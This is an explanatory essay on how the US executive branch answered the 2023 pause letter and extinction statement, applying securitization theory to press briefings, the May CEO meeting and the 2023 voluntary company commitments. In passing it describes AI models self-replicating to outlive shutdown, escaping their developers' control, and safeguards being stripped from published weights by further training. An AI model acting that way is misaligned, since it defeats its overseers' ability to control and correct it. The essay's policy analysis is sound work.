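# How the United States Executive Branch Answered the AI Catastrophe Warnings of 2023

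## The 2023 warnings and three ways a government can answer them

In March and May 2023, AI researchers, company executives and public figures signed two open statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. Over the following year or so, President Joe Biden's White House and the federal agencies obtained safety pledges from AI companies, issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and worked on controls for cloud computing and synthetic DNA. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI's dangers in London. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

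The government may have answered the warnings in one of three ways. Officials may have believed the warnings and acted on them. They may have redirected the alarm toward other problems. Or they may have taken one unusual step against a small part of the danger and left the rest to routine policy. Choosing among these descriptions requires knowing exactly what the signatories asked for and what it means for a government to accept a warning, and the second point is disputed.

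### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". This fallback is the letter's only drastic request to governments.

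The signatories did not want to stop AI research in general. They pointed to other technologies that societies had held back, including human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities). During the six-month pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, independently audited and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials and sets a very high bar for a commercial product.

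The letter presents a mix of dangers in four rhetorical questions: whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The reference list is also mixed, and includes both a well-known critique of the social costs of language models (Bender, Gebru and colleagues on "stochastic parrots") and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. People worried about disinformation and people worried about human extinction could both sign the letter. A government that acted only on propaganda or jobs could therefore claim, with some justification, to be answering it.

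Besides the pause, the signatories wanted lasting government oversight of AI. They asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Most of these measures resemble those already used in drug and aviation regulation.

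Three technical terms recur in the government's documents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. A legislator or an agency can set a compute threshold, a total above which a duty applies to every model. OpenAI had already suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast training compute grows, and the signatories quoted the suggestion and replied, "That point is now." Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so the "model leaks" that the signatories wanted to track are in effect leaks of weights. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm,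 to find its flaws.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the New York Times that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter calling for a pause in March, though few came from the leading laboratories. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The pause did not happen. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

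The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. In 22 words, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. They included the chief executives of the three leading AI companies at the time (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and headed AI research at Meta, did not sign. None of Meta's leaders had signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

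The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that "we didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long menu dilutes the message. He wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about how the harm would come about or what to do. Some signatories did favor specific measures. Altman supported government licenses for the makers of the largest models, and he and two colleagues had proposed an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the press release, Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and an effort equal to the one that went into reducing nuclear risks. But the 22-word statement sets a priority without proposing any measures, so a president could endorse it without committing to a particular policy.

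The March letter is hard to answer because it proposes a specific measure for a loose collection of dangers, and the May statement because it names a specific danger without proposing any measure. Some experts also rejected the premise and thought biased and false output from existing systems was the more pressing problem. Harris addressed this dispute between present harms and extinction in her London speech.

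### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the so-called Copenhagen School developed the idea from the late 1980s. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out at length in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a survey of later research, quotes the book's core definition, in which a speaker uses "a rhetoric of existential threat" and thereby takes an issue out of normal politics.

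A securitizing move is a public claim that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. The referent object is usually the state, but it can be a culture, a species or humanity. The speaker uses the claim to call for an extraordinary measure, an action that breaks with the normal rules or draws on powers kept for emergencies or national defense. Whether the move works depends on the audience, the people whose agreement the speaker needs. According to the 1998 book, a securitized issue exists "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Stritzel (2007) quotes a later formula from Buzan and Wæver, in which the process produces a shared understanding that enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

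Balzacq and colleagues open with George W. Bush persuading a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Bush made the move, the nation was the referent object, the American public was an audience, and invasion was the measure. One reason scholars like the example is that the public's agreement had its effects even though the weapons did not exist.

Buzan and his co-authors borrowed here from the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that does something, such as a promise or a bet. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, illustrates this with the migrant camp at Calais that people called "the Jungle", a name that portrays the camp as lawless and dangerous and so encourages people to treat it accordingly. A securitized danger may still be real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization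 of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American texts about AI, note that successful securitization shows only that someone has portrayed a danger persuasively. Judging whether AI could in fact kill everyone requires other methods.

In the model's standard case, a political leader addresses the public or the legislature. The warnings of 2023 fit the model, except that scientists and company executives were the speakers and the political leader was in the audience. The White House then addressed companies, Congress and other governments, and it did not have to repeat the warnings it had heard.

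### What an audience agrees to

If everything depends on acceptance, the 1998 book says too little about how to recognize it. The book requires only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures. Balzacq and colleagues collect complaints from later scholars, several of whom call the Copenhagen School's account of acceptance "radically" underdeveloped. One proposed remedy is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, and a small change may be weak evidence of acceptance.

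Another difficulty is that there are usually several audiences. The political scientist Mark Salter separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. They also cite Paul Roe's distinction between moral support and a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Roe's case is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead.

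Roe's distinction is awkward to apply to Washington in 2023. An American president who wants to act on a new danger can ask Congress for a law or look for a power that Congress granted long ago for another purpose. In the second case, the formal mandate is decades old and no audience has to agree to anything new. A president can therefore take a step that looks exceptional even if nobody, including the president, has accepted that AI threatens human survival.

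An official can also agree that a threat exists without agreeing to a measure. Balzacq and colleagues distinguish between establishing that a problem is a security problem, fixing the commitments that follow once people accept it as a threat, and opening the way to a particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's sentence makes it easy to stop at the first, since it contains nothing further to agree to. With the March letter, an official could do the reverse, adopting its proposals on watermarks or audits while thinking the talk of replacement by nonhuman minds absurd.

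### Threats, risks and the protection of humanity

The Copenhagen model was built around emergencies, but much of what governments do about danger is less dramatic. Olaf Corry proposed in 2012 that security policy has a second form, concerned with risks. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes a threat as involving a direct causal chain leading to harm, and a risk as concerning the conditions that make some future harm possible. An army on the border is a threat, while a poorly maintained dam is closer to a risk, and the sensible response is to keep inspecting it for as long as it stands.

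Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a version of this distinction from Rhinard and colleagues (2024) and add ordinary politics for comparison. The table follows their scheme, except for the AI examples in the last row, which are only illustrations.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that governments can measure and adjust |
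| What they propose | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance among competing goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
| An AI example | A moratorium on training | Safety tests before release | Weighing new jobs against lost ones |

Risk-based securitization is often milder than threat-based securitization, but Hobson and Corry caution that it can spread security measures further. Emergencies end, at least in principle, while conditions of possible harm are everywhere and never go away. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, in which he contemplates surveillance of the whole planet to stop anyone from developing a civilization-destroying technology.

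Sorting real texts into these columns is a matter of judgment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place the Center for AI Safety's statement in the threat column because it concerns extinction, calls for urgent action and puts AI beside nuclear war. This seems a little generous, since "mitigating the risk" is the language of risk managers and ordinary budgets also have priorities. The case for calling it a threat text rests mostly on the comparison with nuclear war. They classify the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, as risk-based. The scientists there also wrote of existential risks to humanity, but they wanted governments to manage the problem without exceptional measures. By that standard, the Center for AI Safety's statement is hard to place, because it proposes no measures at all.

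Both warnings at least have humanity as their main or only referent object. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization in 2009 for securitization on this scale, where humanity or the whole international order is in danger and one overarching danger organizes many smaller ones. They doubted that such efforts last. People form more lasting attachments to states and civilizations, perhaps because these, unlike humanity, have a visible rival to define themselves against. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied past attempts to rally the great powers against dangers to all of humanity. According to a summary by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he concluded in 2023 that such attempts can succeed when the survival of humanity takes precedence, and fail when rivalry leads the powers to put national security first.

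If Sears is right, a White House that replaced "humanity" with "the United States" would have done harm. But the change is not always harmful, as a good counterexample from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells shows. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may tighten the screening of DNA orders for purely national reasons, and people in other countries are safer as a result. The United States gave up its own biological weapons for national security reasons before states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. National framing becomes dangerous when the fear is of losing a race, since the natural response is to build faster and take less care.

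There is also an argument that officials are right to be wary of treating "humanity" as the thing to be protected. Hobson and Corry point out that people have fought over who counts as human, that powerful states have often called their own interests those of mankind, and that someone has to decide what protecting the species requires. In practice, a security elite in a few rich countries is likely to decide. This is a fair warning about how governments might abuse the claim to protect humanity, but it has less force against a government that declines to make that claim and does nothing about the underlying danger.

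Other scholars reject the distinction between normal and exceptional politics on which the 1998 definition rests, and Balzacq's account of securitization does not rely on it. He examines the practices and policy tools officials use to handle a problem, as well as what they say. This correction is helpful for studying American AI policy, because much of the evidence consists of reporting forms, definitions and deadlines.

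### Three readings of the response

Acceptance would mean that the executive adopted the claim that AI threatens human survival and acted because of it. The evidence would be an official text that names extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, as a danger to humanity and as the reason for some measure. A speech that mentioned extinction but led to no action would show only that the executive agreed about the threat. A strict rule justified on other grounds would not show even that agreement.

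In the selective reframing reading, the executive branch adopted the urgency of the warnings but changed the danger or what was to be protected. For example, an official might respond to a warning about extinction by ordering better defenses for the electricity grid against AI-assisted hacking. Officials can do this without cynicism, because federal agencies have legal responsibilities for power stations, drugs and bank fraud, but none has a statutory duty to preserve the human species. Agencies therefore tend to interpret warnings in terms of their own jobs.

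On the reading of a limited extraordinary measure, the executive used an exceptional power for one narrow part of the danger and ordinary policy for the rest. This reading is mainly about which policy tools the executive used, so it could be true even if officials never mentioned extinction, as long as they used a power that governments normally reserve for emergencies or defense.

More than one of these readings can apply to the same administration. A company pledge might be reframing while a reporting rule from the same autumn is a limited extraordinary measure, and two sections of one executive order might call for different readings. A single verdict on the Biden administration would hide these differences, so it makes sense to judge each act separately.

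### Five tests for each act

The first question is which danger officials name. Extinction, loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and discrimination are different dangers, but a general word such as "catastrophic" can cover several of them. The surrounding text usually shows which one the drafters meant.

Officials may also differ on who or what they say is in danger. They may name humanity, national security, democracy, consumers or a particular patient whose insurer relies on a faulty algorithm. They can name different victims for the same danger, as when they describe a pandemic that would kill people everywhere as a risk to the United States.

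A government's response can be judged by the legal power behind it, regardless of rhetoric. An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds federal agencies and can direct the use of powers the Constitution or Congress has already granted. It cannot create new statutory powers or spend money Congress has not appropriated, it reaches private companies only where existing law allows, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The mildest response is persuasion, which uses no legal power. Officials can go further by using their ordinary authority over agencies and federal purchasing. The strongest options are the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings with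 foreigners.

Even emergency powers are less exceptional than they sound. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act, and the one over Iran has lasted since 1979. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that requiring AI developers to report their training and test results falls within normal politics, since drug and aircraft makers have similar duties. They argue that government registration and control of every system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. The power officials invoke may therefore be more or less exceptional than the burden they impose with it, so both need recording.

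The verbs in a measure ("shall" or "should"), its deadlines and the consequences of ignoring it help show what is binding and on whom. An order may require an agency to write a report without requiring any company to act. A company that publicly promises to test its models may face no penalty if it does not.

The remaining test is whether the act was already under way before the warnings. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed "emergency White House meetings" among the things that had happened since its March letter. That order of events doesn't show that the letter caused the meetings, and the institute had the most reason to see a causal link. Federal work on AI had begun before the letter, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the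 government, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 after many months of drafting. An older project can still be a partial answer if officials sped it up or changed it after the warnings. Where an earlier version survives, the changes are better evidence of influence than anything in the final text.

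## The White House's first replies, March to June 2023

When the pause letter became news in late March 2023, the Biden administration already had a civil-rights document on AI, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks and a set of export controls on advanced chips. Officials spent much of the spring citing the civil-rights document and the risk guide in response to questions that neither was written to answer.

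### What was already in place

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint dealt with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead. The harms it addressed were harms to individuals, mostly unfair treatment and intrusive surveillance. It had no legal force. Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address*, wrote for the Associated Press that it contained no specific enforcement actions and was meant as a call to action for the government.

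The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide that helps organizations find, measure and reduce the harms their AI systems might do to people, institutions and the environment. Most of it concerns familiar problems such as unreliability, insecurity and bias, but the framework also advises developers to safely stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks they cannot yet manage. This advice is closer to the pause letter than anything in the Blueprint, though it leaves the decision to the developer.

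The export controls were the only binding measure of the three. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It justified the rules by saying that China used computing power to modernize its military, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. The rules were meant mainly to protect American national security from a rival state with powerful AI. They limited access to computing power, which the letter's signatories wanted governments to track, but did not stop an American laboratory from training a larger model at home. They also rested on ordinary export-licensing law. The administration treated AI mainly as a civil-rights problem at home and a military one abroad.

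### The press secretary and the pause letter

The White House's first official response was to refer a reporter to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security and foreign policy. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre made the referral, apparently on 29 March, when asked for comment. Her choice of the security staff may have been routine.

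At Jean-Pierre's briefing on 30 March, a reporter told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI and asked whether it would. According to the White House transcript, she replied that the letter raised a number of challenges "addressed directly" in the Blueprint, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the government a consistent approach. She had nothing to announce and didn't say whether the president supported a pause. Her claim about the Blueprint was partly fair, since the signatories also wanted audits and safer products.

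The reporter, Peter Doocy of Fox News, then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* explained that Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause far too weak and wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, because otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter, including hers. She called his delivery "quite something", and later thanked him "for the drama". She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange. The next reporter apologized for moving to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

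The people in the room treated a plainly stated claim about human survival as a joke, but it would be unfair to take this as the administration's considered view. Doocy was needling Jean-Pierre, and she also said that officials understood the signatories' concerns and were taking the matter "very seriously".

Biden was more careful on 4 April, when he met his council of outside science advisers. He spoke of "potential risks to our society, to our economy, to our national security", and mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation (Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*). He compared AI with social media, which he blamed for harming young people's mental health, and again asked Congress for a privacy law. When a reporter asked if AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

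On 25 April the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. They said that existing laws on fair lending, hiring, competition and consumer protection already applied when a company used software to make a decision. The statement carried more force than the Blueprint because the agencies could fine and sue, but it addressed none of the dangers specific to the most powerful models.

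### The meeting of 4 May

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to meet Vice President Harris on 4 May. An unnamed senior official briefed reporters the evening before. The transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (White House, 2023), is the fullest account of official thinking that spring. A reporter asked about ways AI could "go haywire", including hacking and attacks on critical infrastructure. The official listed risks to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. The examples of safety and security risks were "everything from autonomous vehicles to cybersecurity risks and beyond", with no explicit mention of catastrophe.

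The official argued that reducing present harms first would provide the basis for effective responses to the "much more powerful technologies" to come. The argument has some merit. An agency that has learned to test and audit today's systems will be better prepared for the next ones, and companies used to outside testing may resist it less. However, some of these skills carry over better than others. Checking a hiring tool for racial bias teaches an inspector little about whether a very capable system would escape its developers' control, which was one of the fears in the letter.

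Biden dropped in on the meeting. In a video on his Twitter account, quoted by Fox News, he told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". This was much stronger than his "it could be" a month earlier, although he did not specify the danger. The White House's summary of the meeting (2023) referred to "both the current and potential risks AI poses to individuals, society, and national security", and named safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Harris (2023) gave a similar list in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. Two of the four executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement 26 days later.

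The measures announced that day were modest:

- The government would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, for a total of 25.
- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, would publish draft guidance on the agencies' own use of AI, for public comment in the summer.
- AI developers would open their models to public testing in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*, a law firm's summary, named seven participants: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

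Of the three measures, the DEF CON exercise is the most interesting because it was an early government-backed attempt at red-teaming language models. The official on the call said thousands of participants would look for flaws, and the companies would learn of them in time to fix them. But the companies had volunteered, and the participants would judge the models against the values in the Blueprint and the risk framework. None of the three measures placed a legal duty on an AI developer. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* quotes Harris's statement afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. The legal responsibility came from existing laws.

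### After the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. That afternoon a reporter told Jean-Pierre that experts were ranking the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked, "Does President Biden agree?" According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she did not say yes or no. She said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, and that its risks had to be mitigated before its opportunities could be seized. She also recalled the meeting with the chief executives and said that companies had to ensure their products were safe before release.

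Jean-Pierre's answer also repeated a standard line. The official on the 3 May call had told reporters that anyone who wanted AI's benefits had to "start by mitigating its risks", and had attributed the thought to Biden. Her answer is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at the White House thought about extinction. She described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the March letter, but the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) attributed the new statement to "another group". She appears to have confused the two warnings, which suggests that nobody had briefed her closely on the new one.

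Other officials sounded graver. Jen Easterly, who directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, called AI systems the most powerful technology "and maybe weapons in this century". According to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*, she said that governments had controlled nuclear weapons and had reasons not to use them, and that the United States lacked the legal and regulatory regimes to deploy AI safely. Easterly came closer than the press secretary to the signatories' comparison, but she was concerned with governing a dangerous capability and did not predict extinction. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said the government was taking the issue "extremely seriously", according to Fox News.

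The clearest sign that the warnings had reached the president came on 1 June. In *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*, Biden (2023) told the graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He added, "So we've got a lot to deal with." Biden was describing the fear of losing control of AI, but he reported it as the scientists' opinion and proposed nothing to address it. The administration did use the language of catastrophe that week, but about other dangers. Biden had called climate change an "existential threat" moments earlier in the speech, and at the 30 May briefing his budget director, Shalanda Young, had said it was not hyperbole to call a default on the national debt a catastrophe.

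On 20 June, in San Francisco, Biden met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups. The Washington Post called them critics of technology companies in its headline. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a collection of press reports, named guests including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. One outlet listed the topics as jobs, children, bias and prejudice, and information. The meeting was private, so other subjects may have come up.

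### What changed by June

Biden's public remarks in San Francisco lasted about four minutes and closely matched what he had told his science advisers eleven weeks earlier. In April he had wanted to address "potential risks" to society, the economy and national security. In *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*, Biden (2023) spoke of the need to "manage the risks" to the same three, without the word "potential". He again raised privacy, bias and disinformation, made the comparison with social media and asked for a privacy law. Between the two speeches, the extinction statement had come out and scientists had told the president that they feared losing control of AI, but he added no danger to his list.

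The tone had changed much more since March, when people in the briefing room laughed. By early May Biden was talking of "enormous danger", and at a news conference in June he called technological change "staggering". Staff were also working faster. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, 20 June) that senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week on AI policy since earlier in the spring. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told him, "You've got to measure time in weeks." Officials expected to announce executive orders and company commitments that summer.

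The urgency grew, but the dangers officials named stayed almost the same. The evidence from these months suggests that officials selectively reframed the warnings rather than accepted them. They mostly did this by answering warnings about extinction with concerns they already had, such as bias and privacy.

### ChatGPT or the warnings

The new urgency could have come from the warnings or from ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022, which millions of people were soon using. Diamond's reporting suggests it was ChatGPT. At an Oval Office meeting in early April, an aide asked ChatGPT to summarize a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware in the form of a Bruce Springsteen song. It produced the lyrics at once, which impressed Biden. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority. According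 to Diamond, this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks, which would put the change before the pause letter or very close to it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI policy at the White House until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear".

The warnings may also have influenced the White House. The Oval Office demonstration took place within days of the letter's publication, so the effects of the two are hard to separate by date. ChatGPT's success was also part of the reason people listened to the researchers. And Biden's remark on 1 June that AI might overtake human planning must have come from scientists, since a chatbot's song about the Delaware River wouldn't suggest it.

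The content of the policy is better evidence than its timing for choosing between the explanations. If the warnings had been the main cause, officials would probably have begun to talk about loss of control, or at least about the most powerful future models, soon after 29 March and again after 30 May. They mostly talked about the safety of products on sale. They preferred to compare AI to social media, a consumer technology that Washington had failed to regulate in time, whereas the signatories of the May statement compared its risks to pandemics and nuclear war. Biden asked for privacy rules, protection for children and safety checks before release, which is what a government worried about repeating the social media mistake would want.

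Diamond relied heavily on White House aides and advisers, who had an interest in showing that the administration was ahead of events. His chronology is also loose. He mentions industry warnings of extinction before describing the spring's meetings, although the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Some evidence from the time does support his account. Jean-Pierre told reporters on 30 March that a government-wide process was under way, only a day after the letter became news, and agencies rarely start anything comprehensive that fast. However, she gave no details, and people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was paying too little attention to AI. The process may have existed before the letter but done little.

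## The voluntary commitments of July and September 2023

On 21 July 2023, a month after the San Francisco meeting, Biden hosted seven companies at the White House to announce promises about how they would develop AI. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also promised an executive order and work on legislation. On 12 September eight more companies made similar promises: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

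The July list included most of the companies relevant to the 2023 warnings. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the seven signatories were most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most capable systems (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The September group was more mixed and included Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, and Scale AI, which prepares data that other companies use to train their models.

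In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the full text of the commitments, White House officials wrote that America had to protect "our society, our economy, and our national security", the same three things Biden had named in April and June. The document does not contain the words "extinction" or "catastrophe". It lists eight pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

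The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for all major public releases of new models within the pledges' scope. They said they would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, meaning the ways a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use such weapons.
- Cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The drafters added that these abilities can also help defenders, so a company might reasonably leave them in.
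- The effects of connecting models to other systems and tools, including "the capacity to control physical systems".
- The capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".
- Societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Some research supported the weapons item. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS commentators, recalled that researchers had reversed the purpose of an AI tool for discovering medicines, and that it had proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. He also thought there was no straightforward way to find every dangerous ability in a model, which is a good reason to involve outside testers.

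Of the items companies agreed to test for, self-replication is the closest to the fear of losing control of AI. A model that could copy itself onto other computers might keep running after its developer had shut down the original. Biden had only mentioned that fear in his speech to the Air Force cadets. Seven weeks later, companies agreed at the White House to test for an ability that would make such a loss of control possible, which went further than any official statement that spring.

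It is less clear that the warnings put self-replication on the list. Some of the pledges matched practices already common among the signatories, and the companies agreed only to what they wanted, as the law firm Kelley Drye conceded in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, so the idea of testing for self-replication may have come from the companies. The text does not explain why self-replication is dangerous and lists it between robots and bias as one of five topics.

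The larger weakness is that the red-teaming pledge did not stop a company from releasing a model that tested badly. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders could test the final version. Nor did the companies agree on a common set of tests, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. A company could discover that its model was able to replicate itself, report this and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for systems that were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but the companies promised tests without setting a standard that models had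 to meet.

The pledge also applied only to models meant for public release. The July wording did not require a company to red-team a very capable model that it trained and used only internally. The pause letter was about training, though, and a model could escape its developers from inside the company that built it.

In September the drafters loosened the list, so that companies must attend to the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023). This makes sense for a company like Adobe, since an image generator is unlikely to help anyone build a radiological weapon. But the company decides what is relevant, and it may not know a model's capabilities until it has tested them.

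A year after the first announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for self-replication. Meta replied that it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That assessment is relevant, because a model would probably have to break into or rent other computers to spread, but it is not the test that Meta had promised to take seriously.

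### Guarding the weights

The companies also promised to invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, so that nobody could steal a model's weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards. They agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models as "core intellectual property", limit access to employees whose jobs required it, set up a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment.

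The security commitment partly answers the pause letter, whose signatories had wanted to prevent and track leaks of models. It also suited the companies because, as Fist pointed out, a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so any owner would want to protect it. The standard for the insider-threat program is the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with lax security could meet it by being equally lax about its models.

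Officials also had a national-security reason. Ee and O'Brien cite warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, that adversaries such as China might try to steal the companies' models. The government had already briefed the laboratories on such threats. The danger here is that a rival state could gain a powerful American technology, the same concern that lay behind the chip export controls of 2022. The same security measures would also keep a dangerous model away from a terrorist group.

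The companies promised to prevent theft and leaks of model weights, but not to keep the weights secret. According to the fact sheet, they agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole". Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model a few days before the White House event, and within a day someone had posted a version of one variant with the safeguards removed. Fist likewise pointed out that training a published model a little further can bring back behavior that its developer had suppressed.

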